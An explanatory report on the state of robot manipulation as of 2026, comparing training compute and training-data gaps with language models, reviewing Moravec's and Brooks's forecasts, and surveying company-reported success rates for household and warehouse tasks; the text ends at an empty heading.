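Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has compared the training compute of robotics models with that of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It looked at manipulation models, which control robot arms and hands, and included only those tested on a real robot. In August 2025, the largest of these typically used about 1% as much training compute as frontier models.

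The table lists some of its estimates. The fourth column gives the time the same training would take on a computer running constantly at Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing speed.

| Model | Date | Training compute, FLOP | Time at 10^14 per second | Grok 4's total divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's robot hand for the Rubik's cube | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10^20 | 100 days | 580,000 |
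| π0.5, from Physical Intelligence | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 19 years | 8,200 |
| GR00T N1.5, from NVIDIA | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 180 years | 860 |
| A Cosmos video model adapted to robots | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 440 years | 360 |
| Grok 4, a frontier model from xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 years | 1 |

Epoch AI's 1% figure comes from comparing two trend lines. The three robot models from 2025 fall further behind Grok 4 than that because Grok 4 was above its line and they were below theirs. The line for robots is also uncertain. The gap could be anywhere from about 13-fold to 540-fold, using opposite ends of the 90% intervals.

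The robot figures include all the training behind any network that affects the robot's actions. Most robot models start from a model already trained on text and images, and that earlier training usually accounts for most of the total. The largest robot-specific training effort Epoch AI found, for GR00T N1.5, used about 10^23 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of Grok 4's total.

Some omissions could change this result. Epoch AI left out many models whose training compute it could not estimate well enough, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. That model is built on a general-purpose Gemini model, whose training compute would count toward its total, so including it would probably have narrowed the gap. Epoch AI also left out the computing used for simulations and artificial training data. One of NVIDIA's Cosmos models, which generate such data, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than any robot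 model on the list.

The survey ended in July 2025, so the 1% figure applies to the robot models of that time. Newer ones also build on general models. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Edge, announced in July 2026, has four billion connection strengths, and developers can adapt it to a particular robot in about a day.

Epoch AI concluded that a lack of computing power was not holding back robot manipulation. Several of the laboratories that build the strongest robot models also train far larger language models, so they could presumably have used more computing for robots if they had expected it to help. This is a reasonable inference from how companies behave, but nobody on Epoch's list had tested it by training a robot model with as much computing as Grok 4. Epoch suspected a shortage of robot data instead, and perhaps limits in the robots' hardware. Its evidence for the data shortage came from correspondence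 with experts and public commentary.

Moravec's 1998 plan to train robots on a factory computer about 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers has held up surprisingly well. If a robot's computer ran at 10^14 operations per second, the factory computer would do about 2.6 × 10^23 operations in 30 days, which is between the totals used to train π0.5 and GR00T N1.5.

### Sufficient or necessary?

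By the generous count, robots can now carry several times the computing power that Moravec thought a human brain had. That has not been enough on its own to produce a robot that can do the full range of physical work a person can.

Most robots are 12-fold short by the strict count, but that doesn't mean the test hasn't been run, because a laboratory robot doesn't have to carry its computer or use a cheap one. In 2009, a Radeon HD 5970 graphics card cost about $600 and could do up to 4.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second. A laboratory could have bought 22 of them for about $13,000, with a combined peak above 10^14 operations per second, but no human-level robot followed.

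But hardware still limited training in 2009. Those cards would have needed about 19 years at full speed to train π0.5, and BlueGene/L, the fastest computer in the world in 2005, would have needed 14 years. At its Linpack speed, LineShine would take less than eight hours. A researcher in 2005 who knew exactly how to train a robot model could have run the finished model but not trained it. Computing power was therefore still part of the problem, but Moravec's 100,000-fold shortfall did not measure the computing power needed for training.

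The lack of human-level robots in 2026 does not contradict Moravec's schedule either. He expected the $1,000 machine about ten years before robots matched people, and the subheading of his Scientific American article gave a date as late as 2050 for robots starting to rival human intelligence.

The history of computer hardware also doesn't show whether a robot needs 10^14 operations per second to match people. A robot that matched people with far less computing power would prove that it doesn't, but nobody has built one.

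## What can robots do now, compared with what was forecast?

Moravec expected robots to develop in four generations, each with the mental power of a more advanced animal. He gave dates for all four in his 2003 article in Communications of the ACM and for two of them in his 2008 article in Scientific American.

| Generation | Date given in 2003 | Date given in 2008 | What the robots would do |
|---|---|---|---|
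| Lizard-like | Perhaps 2020 | 2010 | Almost any simple chore, by following a program |
| Mouse-like | About 2033 | None | Adapt, and improve with practice |
| Monkey-like | About 2043 | None | Rehearse actions mentally and learn by imitation |
| Human-like | About 2053 | 2040 | Abstract and generalize |

In 2008 Moravec expected the first generation by 2010, ten years sooner than he had forecast in 2003. The 2010 date may be left over from the 1999 article that his 2008 article updated.

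First-generation robots would be the size of people and would fail whenever they met a situation their program did not cover. Second-generation robots would slowly get better at a job through rewards for working quickly and penalties for breaking or hitting things. The third generation would try out actions in a simulation of its surroundings before moving. The fourth would combine that simulation with a program that could reason.

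Rodney Brooks set no dates for the two goals he described to Spinney in 2005, a six-year-old's dexterity and a toddler's object recognition.

### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged how well robots could do 14 specific tasks. They chose tasks that had economic value, used skills useful elsewhere and had enough public evidence to assess. For each task, they considered the best robot of any shape and looked at its success rate, speed, cost and transfer, meaning its success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data.

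They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. That rules out most factory robots, which follow a script or a remote operator. Rivière and Denain did not test the robots themselves, so their ratings depend on papers, company videos, commercial use and interviews with roboticists. They sorted the tasks into five levels of readiness:

| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
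| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled places | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
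| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in limited areas or roles | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and have proved their value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot level, but only one of the 11 tasks that mainly involve handling objects had done so, which was warehouse picking. Brooks had described the same divide in 2005. Rivière and Denain attribute it to navigation's greater margin for error. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without harm, but a hand that far off would miss the glass it was reaching for. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to reality more reliably.

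In warehouses, Amazon's Vulcan arm stows and picks items as different as books and bags of Skittles at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, once an employee has brought it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Warehouses make the work easier because their owners can arrange them around the robots. Vulcan, for example, works in an area closed to people.

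No robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC. In easier settings, one research robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL reported that humanoid robots plugged flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. These robots could easily reach the sockets, whereas the inside of a PC is cramped and hard to see into.

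Moravec had listed assembling kit furniture in 2003 among the jobs computers were not doing. The closest any robot had come was at Berkeley, where one held planks of a single type in place while a person drove all the screws.

Laundry was further along. The company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding t-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. The company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed inspection. But towels and napkins are much more uniform than a family's clothes.

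Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But the longer hours only partly make up for the slower speed. In 20 hours, a robot at a third of human speed does less than seven hours of human work, and one at a tenth does two. To match an eight-hour shift, a robot can be at most 2.5 times slower than a person. Their argument works better for homes, where it is fine for the laundry to take all afternoon.

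They consider transfer the main bottleneck. Laundry and tidying were the only tasks for which they found good evidence that robots could cope with new homes and objects. In most other demonstrations, the developers had trained the robot for a specific task in a specific setting.

### Counting failures

Two months after the survey, the company Generalist announced GEN-1, a robot foundation model. This is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many robot tasks. Generalist compared GEN-1 with GEN-0, its model from November 2025, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no broad training. Each figure is the company's own:

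| Task | No broad training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The average success rate rose by about half from GEN-0 to GEN-1, from 64% to 99%, while the failure rate fell 36-fold, from 36% to 1%, or about one and a half orders of magnitude. Going from 99% to 99.9% success would cut failures by another order of magnitude, though it would add less than one percentage point to the success rate.

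Failures are the better measure for most practical purposes because they add up over a long job. If a chore has ten steps and the robot has to get every one right, it finishes about once in 87 attempts with 64% success at each step, and nine times out of ten with 99%.

GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and for an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. In another demonstration, it packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help, so its failure rate at that task is probably below 1 in 600. This estimate assumes that the run was typical, but Generalist chose which runs to publish.

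Moravec had found that customers for mobile robots wanted six months of work without a serious problem. A robot folding boxes at GEN-1's speed for 40 hours a week would fold about 310,000 in six months. At a 99% success rate, it would fail about 3,100 times. To fail only once, it would have to be about three and a half orders of magnitude more reliable. A crumpled box is much less serious than a cart falling down the stairs, so many factories could accept a 1% failure rate. But Generalist acknowledged that GEN-1 had not reached 99% success on every task it tried, and that some jobs would need higher success rates or speeds than it had reached.

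### Why an unfamiliar home is harder

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected the hardest to take up to a year and a half. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. Its robots washed windows and spread peanut butter, among other tasks.

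Holson was amazed at the speed, but he warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting and sock. Rivière and Denain report that even in the settings it chose, Physical Intelligence averaged a success rate of only about 52% across the challenges.

The warning follows from how robots learn. Usually a person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times by remote control (teleoperation), and the developers then train a network to produce the same movements from the same camera images. If every image shows one sock on one table, the network can do equally well by using the sock or the edge of the table as its guide. If it relies on the table, the mistake stays hidden until someone moves the sock to another room.

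Homes also differ in many ways at once. If only five things varied, such as the lighting and the height of the bed, and each had ten versions, there would be 100,000 combinations. A demonstration in one room covers one of them. A robot doesn't need to practise every combination if it has learned which differences it can ignore, but the demonstration can't show whether it has. Factories avoid the problem by keeping everything the same, while a household robot would have to cope with changes such as new bedding.

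The choice of tasks also matters, since companies naturally show what their robots do best. In the same month that Generalist reported its 99%, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported Stanford's finding that robots failed roughly 88% of household tasks. Both figures can be right, because any average depends on which tasks the testers include and how strictly they mark them.

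### Figure's test in 30 homes

In September 2026, Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, tested its robots in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area without any new training, according to its chief executive (Adcock, 2026). The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. With a new model called Helix 2.5, they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model without the same preparation (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

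The marking was strict, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. To pass the tidying task, a robot had to put away all of 13 to 15 toys. A partly finished task earned no credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. Figure also checked that the toys, towels and bedding were not in the examples it used to teach the three tasks.

The comparison with the 9% model makes this more informative than a demonstration. Both models had the same design and learned the three tasks from the same examples, but only Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour. The difference in their results is therefore good evidence that broad experience helps a robot in unfamiliar places.

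The gain looks smaller in orders of magnitude than in percentages. Successes rose sixfold, but failures only halved, from 91 in 100 to 44 in 100. If the three chores were equally hard and independent, a robot would complete all three in fewer than one home in five. Figure had already taught the robot all three chores in other places, so the trial tested whether it could do a known chore in a new home. A general-purpose robot would also have to do chores that nobody had taught it.

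### New tasks

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though it did not always succeed on the first try. A year later, the company's *π0.7* (2026) reported tests on unfamiliar tasks. A robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made several false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several rounds of coaching, the company's researchers trained a planning model on the spoken instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a coach.

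The researchers searched their training data for the source of this ability. In their own recordings, they found only two episodes with an air fryer, both of a robot closing one. They also found some footage in a public dataset. The robot must have combined these with skills from other tasks and with knowledge from text and pictures on the web.

In another test, π0.7 folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had no examples of those arms folding anything. It succeeded as often as human operators did on their first attempts with the same arms. The operators averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots, so the comparison is demanding, but it is only with people working by remote control.

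Generalist went further in August 2026 with a model that can learn a task from one example. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes tests on ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The robot received a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, then tried the task with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time, and 83% after a very short round of training on five minutes of examples.

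GEN-1.5 sometimes did a task differently from the examples it was trained on. After training on examples of a person sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it swept with a banana when there was no brush. Given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. As far as Generalist could tell, no training example showed a dustpan used that way.

The table compares the results by how much was new to the robot. The companies measured different tasks in different ways, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

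| Robot and task | What was new | Success | Failures in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Individual items | 99% to 99.9% | 1 to 10 |
| DYNA, folding napkins | Little | 99.4% | 6 |
| GEN-1, three packing and servicing tasks | Little | 99% | 10 |
| GEN-1.5, after five minutes of examples | The task | 83% | 170 |
| GEN-1.5, after one example | The task | 59% | 410 |
| Helix 2.5, three household chores | The home and the objects | 56% | 440 |

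Robots fail roughly 10 to 100 times as often when the task or the home is new (17% to 44% of tries) as when little is new (about 1% or less).

### Is the problem going away?

Generalist argues that once a model has had enough broad training, teaching it a new task takes almost no further effort. The company compares a single demonstration to reminding the model of something it almost knows. The model's success rates were still rising with more training, and the company saw no sign of a limit. Ai, Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence make a similar case in *π0.7*. They argue that language models can combine old skills into new ones, that earlier robot models rarely could, and that their own model has begun to.

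Holson has also shortened his estimate for home robots, from at least 15 years away to at least six. But he considers reliability and safety the biggest remaining problems, and he estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data as the last.

The trend is real by the companies' own numbers, but the optimists are extrapolating from short, simple tasks. A 12-second demonstration can show a robot how to open a jar, but not how to clean a kitchen, where the dishwasher may be nearly full and food may have dried on the plates. Rivière and Denain found no tests of such variations.

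Nearly all of these results also come from the companies that built the robots. Independent tests are expensive because someone has to own the hardware and reset the scene after every attempt. They can also be manipulated, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains. On RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot models, some teams signed up as assessors but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. Outsiders may soon be able to check more of the companies' figures, because on October 13, 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial version of its latest models to outside users, who can adapt them to their own robots.

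### From demonstration to daily work

A robot that works may still not be worth using. In October 2025, Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms in a warehouse (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*). By February 25, 2026, Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations, though it planned to reuse the technology.

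Driverless cars show how long the last improvements in reliability can take. Holson points out that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred the cars from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure. The cars are now very reliable in ordinary traffic but can still fail in rare situations.

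Wheeled warehouse robots have spread much further. Moravec counted only 10,000 commercial mobile robots at work worldwide in 2008, though in 2003 he had put the number of self-guided industrial vehicles at about 100,000. Amazon alone deployed its millionth robot in 2025, about 10 times the larger count and 100 times the smaller, though most of its robots have limited autonomy. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business.

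### Brooks's two goals

Robots have come close to a toddler's object recognition. Warehouse robots handle thousands of types of object. After training on jars alone, GEN-1.5 could twist the lids off cups and bottles it had never seen, which required working out where to hold each one. This is very close to Brooks's example of recognizing a cup whatever its shape or size. His complaint that robots did not really understand the objects they met is harder to judge, because understanding an object also includes knowing its state and predicting what will happen to it next.

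Robots are still some way from the dexterity of a six-year-old, which Brooks's test measured by tying a shoelace. Rivière and Denain describe a Google DeepMind robot that laced shoes about four times slower than a person. It succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% on a messier version after 3,000. A ByteDance robot threaded laces through eyelets with 83% success. A child who can tie one pair of shoes can usually tie another, but neither company showed its robot handling other shoes.

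Other robots have put earphones into a charging case and turned a key in a lock. Each of these skills is impressive by the standard of Brooks's six-year-old, but no robot has shown all of them as reliably as a child would.

Most of these robots also have little or no sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots completed their 11 challenges by sight alone. Wrist cameras show how the rubber fingertips and the object bend, and the network infers the force from that. Holson had expected tasks like turning a key to require force sensors, and was surprised that they didn't. But a camera can't see inside a pocket, and Holson says nobody yet knows how a robot without good touch would find keys in one. McCarthy had also used finding keys in a pocket as an example of a skill that AI lacked.

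### Moravec's four generations

The lizard-like robot missed both of its dates. Moravec wanted one machine that people could program for almost any simple chore, and no such machine existed in 2010 or 2020. The chores he listed have fared very differently:

| Chore | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vacuuming, mowing lawns | Common products, usually a separate machine for each |
| Delivering things | Commercial in warehouses; pilot services for food in a few cities |
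| Picking up clutter | Works in some unfamiliar homes, with frequent failures |
| Opening doors | Research demonstrations |
| Taking out the garbage | Parts of the task shown in research |

Such a table can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that had removed a trash bag from an indoor bin or tied one shut. In April, Ai and colleagues listed taking out a trash bag among the tasks that π0.7 performed reliably without special training.

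Moravec was wrong about the method too. He thought programmers would write an application for each chore, but the robots that now fold laundry learned to do it from examples. They began to cope with surprises, which he had not expected until the second generation, before any robot had mastered all the first-generation chores.

The learning Moravec expected in mouse-like robots by about 2033 already exists in a different form. Physical Intelligence labels recorded attempts with their speed, mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5, so that the model can learn from both good and bad attempts and aim for the good ones. This closely resembles Moravec's rewards for fast work and penalties for breaking things. However, he imagined a robot that would improve by itself in its owner's house, whereas engineers now collect the experience and retrain the model.

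Parts of the monkey-like generation have arrived well before 2043. GEN-1.5 learns by imitation, and in some cases it can copy a task after watching a person's bare hands through the robot's cameras. π0.7 can do a simple kind of mental rehearsal, in which a second network generates a picture of how the scene should look after the next step and the robot moves to match it. That network started from an image generator trained on data from the web, whereas Moravec thought such simulators would take thousands of programmers to build.

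He expected abstract reasoning to come last, as an addition to robots that already understood the physical world. Instead it came first, in language models without bodies. Companies such as Figure now use those models to help robots keep track of a task. Holson once doubted this would help much, because working out the steps for making tea is easy compared with picking up the teapot.

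## How much robot training data is missing?

Robots fail most often in homes and on tasks that are new to them, and many roboticists blame a shortage of training examples. They now usually express the distance to general robot intelligence as a data gap, the ratio of the data used to train language models to the robot data that exists.

Estimates of how much robot training data is missing are based on the success of language models. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that language models' training sets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the largest models are now trained on tens of trillions. People had already written most of that text for other reasons, and about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Each passage also supplies many training examples, because a program can cut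 it off at any point and have the model predict what comes next.

A robot model has to predict the next movement instead, so it needs recordings that combine camera images with the positions of the robot's joints. No one produces such recordings in everyday life, so someone has to make them on purpose. Teleoperation best matches the robot's own abilities, but every hour of it requires a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes the movements clumsy. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

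### One year against 100,000

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a widely quoted estimate of the gap in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of teleoperated robot recordings came to about one year. The gap was therefore five orders of magnitude, which happens to match Moravec's shortfall in computing power.

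Goldberg did not show the conversion, but text alone gives nearly the same answer:

1. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words.
2. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 45 billion minutes to get through them.
3. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the reading takes about 86,000 years without sleep.

The one year of robot data is also easy to check. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 on more than 10,000 hours of recordings, and a year has 8,766 hours.

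Goldberg remarked that at this rate a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. That assumes companies keep collecting only one year of data per year. The missing data comes to 877 million hours, which about 440,000 people working full time could record in a year. At $20 an hour, their wages would total $17.5 billion, not including the cost of the robots. Large AI companies could afford this if they were sure it would work.

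### Larger collections, but few robots

Collections grew quickly after Goldberg's estimate. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, with more than 10,000 hours being added every week. By April 2026 the company had 500,000 hours for GEN-1. These totals equal 31 and 57 years of continuous recording. Since 100,000 years is about 1,750 times the larger total, the gap on this count shrank from five orders of magnitude to just over three in about eight months.

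However, Goldberg was counting a different kind of recording, video combined with a robot's motion commands. Generalist has since explained that it trained the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, using recordings from inexpensive devices that people wore while they worked. It adds robot data only at the end, about one hour for each task.

Xiaomi (2026) similarly trained a model on 100,000 hours of recordings from UMI devices, handheld grippers with a camera that people use in place of their fingers. The recordings cover more than 1,700 settings, from homes to industrial sites. That was too much to label by hand, so another AI model described how the gripper and the objects moved in each short clip. Xiaomi also collected 7,200 hours of data with robots in real homes.

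The largest collection reported by December 2026 is NVIDIA's Human-1M, which *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) describes as a million hours of first-person video with continuous tracking of the head and hands. NVIDIA has released a tenth of it publicly, and partners in its Cosmos Coalition can use the whole set, according to ifeng Tech's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026). The older first-person collection Ego4D has 3,670 hours.

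The Chinese company Riemann Dynamics had hoped to be the first to reach a million hours. QbitAI's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) reported in August that the company had trained a model on 232,000 hours and planned to reach a million by the end of the year. It also quoted an estimate that only about 500,000 hours of high-quality data existed worldwide, which looks too low, since Generalist alone had reported that much in April.

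The next table separates recordings of robots from recordings of people. Open X-Embodiment pools 60 research datasets from 22 kinds of robot. Its hours are an estimate based on its roughly one million recordings and the average recording length in two similar collections, AgiBot World (11 seconds) and DROID (17 seconds). Package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, together recorded 22 years of work in four years.

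| Collection | Who or what does the work | Hours | Years | 100,000 years divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Robots | 3,000 to 4,600 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 190,000 to 290,000 |
| Xiaomi, in homes | Robots | 7,200 | 0.8 | 120,000 |
| π0 | Robots | 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 |
| Xiaomi, handheld grippers | People | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| Ambi Robotics | Robots, sorting packages | 190,000 | 22 | 4,500 |
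| GEN-0 | People | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 |
| GEN-1 | People | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 |
| Human-1M | People | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 |

The robots in the table are still about five orders of magnitude short of the training data they need, except for Ambi's machines, which do one kind of job. Nearly all the progress has come from recording people.

### Other ways to count

The gap also depends on which language model is used for comparison. By the same reading-speed calculation, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take a person about 1,700 years to read. GEN-1's training set is only 30 times smaller, and Human-1M is 15 times smaller. Generalist compares GEN-1 to GPT-3 because GPT-3 was already useful for some paid work, such as writing advertisements.

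Counting recorded numbers instead of hours shrinks the gap further. π0 controls a robot by outputting up to 18 numbers 50 times a second, according to Zhong and colleagues. At that rate, GEN-1's 500,000 hours would contain 1.6 trillion numbers, about a ninth of a language model's 15 trillion training tokens. Most of these numbers are redundant, though, because a joint hardly moves in a fiftieth of a second. Zhong and colleagues describe a method that compresses such sequences up to 13-fold, which would widen the gap to up to about 120-fold.

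At the other extreme, the Chinese start-up RoboScience has estimated that robotics is short of data by a factor of between a million and 100 million, according to Yicai's *机器人为什么还不够聪明？* (2026). Its co-founder Wang Tao put the largest collections of real-robot data at about 300,000 hours. A hundred million times that is 30 trillion hours, about as long as everyone on Earth together spends awake in eight months. Wang also said that even 100 million hours, about 330 times the largest collections, might not be enough. This is consistent with the start-up's estimate only if 100 million hours would still be too little by several orders of magnitude.

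RoboScience has a commercial reason to stress the shortage, since it generates training data from internet video and simulation for a few Chinese cents per example. Wang's 300,000 hours would cut Goldberg's gap to about 2,900-fold if they came from robots. But Wang may have counted the 270,000 hours of data used to train GEN-0, which came from people, since the two figures are close.

Peng Pai, co-founder of the robot company COWAROBOT, doubts that anyone can calculate how many hours of training data robots need. At a panel reported in Huxiu's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), he said that many estimates simply convert the token counts of language models into hours, and that nobody can yet prove them right or wrong. Hours also differ greatly in value. Peng, whose company works on robots for city streets, said that 100 kilometres on an empty road may teach a model almost nothing, while one plastic bag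 at a busy market junction can reveal that the cameras and the laser scanner give conflicting readings of soft obstacles.

### Do robots need as much data as language models?

Goldberg's gap matters only if robots need about as much experience as a language model needs text, and children learn from far less. By the age of six, a child has been awake for roughly 27,000 hours. GEN-1's training set is 18 times as long and Human-1M is 37 times as long. Since no robot has the all-round dexterity of a six-year-old, a lack of hours can't be the whole explanation.

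The recordings mostly lack what children get from feeling pressure, weight and slipping, and from choosing what to try next and seeing what happens. Children also start with a nervous system shaped by evolution, and they practise with the body they will keep using, whereas GEN-1 has to apply human movements to a robot's arms. Generalist's recordings are much more varied, though, because they come from thousands of homes, warehouses and other workplaces, while a child spends most of those 27,000 hours in a few places.

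The true requirement could be higher than Goldberg's estimate, judging by how much text language models are trained on. A child who hears 15,000 words a day has heard about 33 million by the age of six. A model trained on 11 trillion words gets about 340,000 times as many. If robots learned to move just as inefficiently, they would need 340,000 times 27,000 hours, or about a million years, ten times Goldberg's figure.

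This is probably too pessimistic. A language model also learns law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, so much of the extra text covers subjects a household robot could do without. But the two comparisons put the requirement anywhere from three years to a million, a range of more than five orders of magnitude. The uncertainty about how much data robots need is therefore larger than the gap between GEN-1 and Goldberg's target.

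### What do the scaling results measure?

Experiments that vary the amount of data are more informative than analogies. Generalist trained versions of GEN-0 on different fractions of its recordings, then gave each version further training on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More of the original data improved the results on all 16. The improvement followed a power law:

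L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the model's error, D is the number of recorded movements in the original training set, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. The value of α determines how quickly the error falls as data is added. Ten times as much data would halve the error if α were 0.3, but would reduce it by only a fifth if α were 0.1. At 0.1, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data.

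The error measures how far the model's predicted movements are from those in recordings it has not seen, which is different from how often a robot fails at a task. A robot may predict nearly every movement well, then drift slightly out of position and meet a situation that no recording covers. A model can also choose a good way of folding a shirt and still have a higher error because the person in the recording folded it differently. For that reason the error can't fall to zero, although the formula allows it.

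Generalist also tested the models on real robots, with assessors who did not know which model they were watching. With only 5.6 hours of task examples, models trained on more of the original data succeeded more often. The best success rates, up to 99% in some cases, required all the original data and more than 550 hours of task examples. GEN-1 later reached 99% on several tasks with about one hour of examples each, so better general training can replace many hours of task examples.

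As the training data grew, versions of GEN-0 with a billion connection strengths soon stopped improving, while those with seven billion continued to improve, so closing the data gap would require more training compute as well. Generalist also says that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume. It compared eight training sets from different suppliers and collection methods, but the errors of models trained on them differed by less than 5% on dexterous tasks, which is weak support for such a strong claim.

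Other companies have found the same trend. NVIDIA increased the first-person video behind its model GR00T N1.7 from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, which more than doubled the average share of a task that the robot completed. Another twentyfold increase would take 400,000 hours, and the share completed can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%. Xiaomi's prediction errors also fell steadily with more data and larger models. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that success on real robots rose as well, with no clear sign of levelling off.

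Xiaomi then taught its model four jobs, including refilling a printer and loading laundry. With an average of less than ten hours of demonstrations per job, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. With up to four times as many hours, it reached 85%. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the 100,000 hours.

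These results are good evidence that robot models have not run out of useful data to learn from. They do not show how much data is missing, because nobody knows how low the prediction error must be before a robot can clean an unfamiliar kitchen. Generalist's announcement of GEN-0 included the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but the company then almost doubled its collection in five months. In July 2026 Xiaomi still considered a shortage of data the main limit on robot models.

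### Simulation

Simulation could supply any number of hours of practice. Ten thousand simulated robots running ten times faster than real time would accumulate 100,000 years of practice in one year. Software can also multiply human demonstrations. MimicGen turned about 200 into 50,000 by changing the scene and adjusting the recorded movements to fit, though 250 variations on one demonstration contain much less information than 250 separate demonstrations.

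Goldberg argues that simulation is not accurate enough to teach robots to handle objects. It works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but handling depends on friction, tiny deformations and contacts that change from moment to moment. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot may therefore learn a grasp that looks right in simulation but fails on a real object.

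Simulation has progressed since Goldberg wrote this. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an NVIDIA blog post, describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. NVIDIA's simulator can now model cloth, cables and hands with many joints. One company, MicroAGI, trains a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables in a simulation that AI agents help to build and adjust. But NVIDIA sells the computers that run such simulations, and the post gives no success rate for the cable task. It is better evidence that people are trying simulation for delicate work than that the accuracy problem is solved.

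Simulation can supply data that is hard to record in the real world. The panel that Huxiu reported on cited dangerous places, such as nuclear power plants, and quantities that cameras can't capture, such as the stress inside a robot's arm. Engineers can also make a simulated robot fail thousands of times without breaking anything, which gives the model examples of what to avoid.

### Internet video

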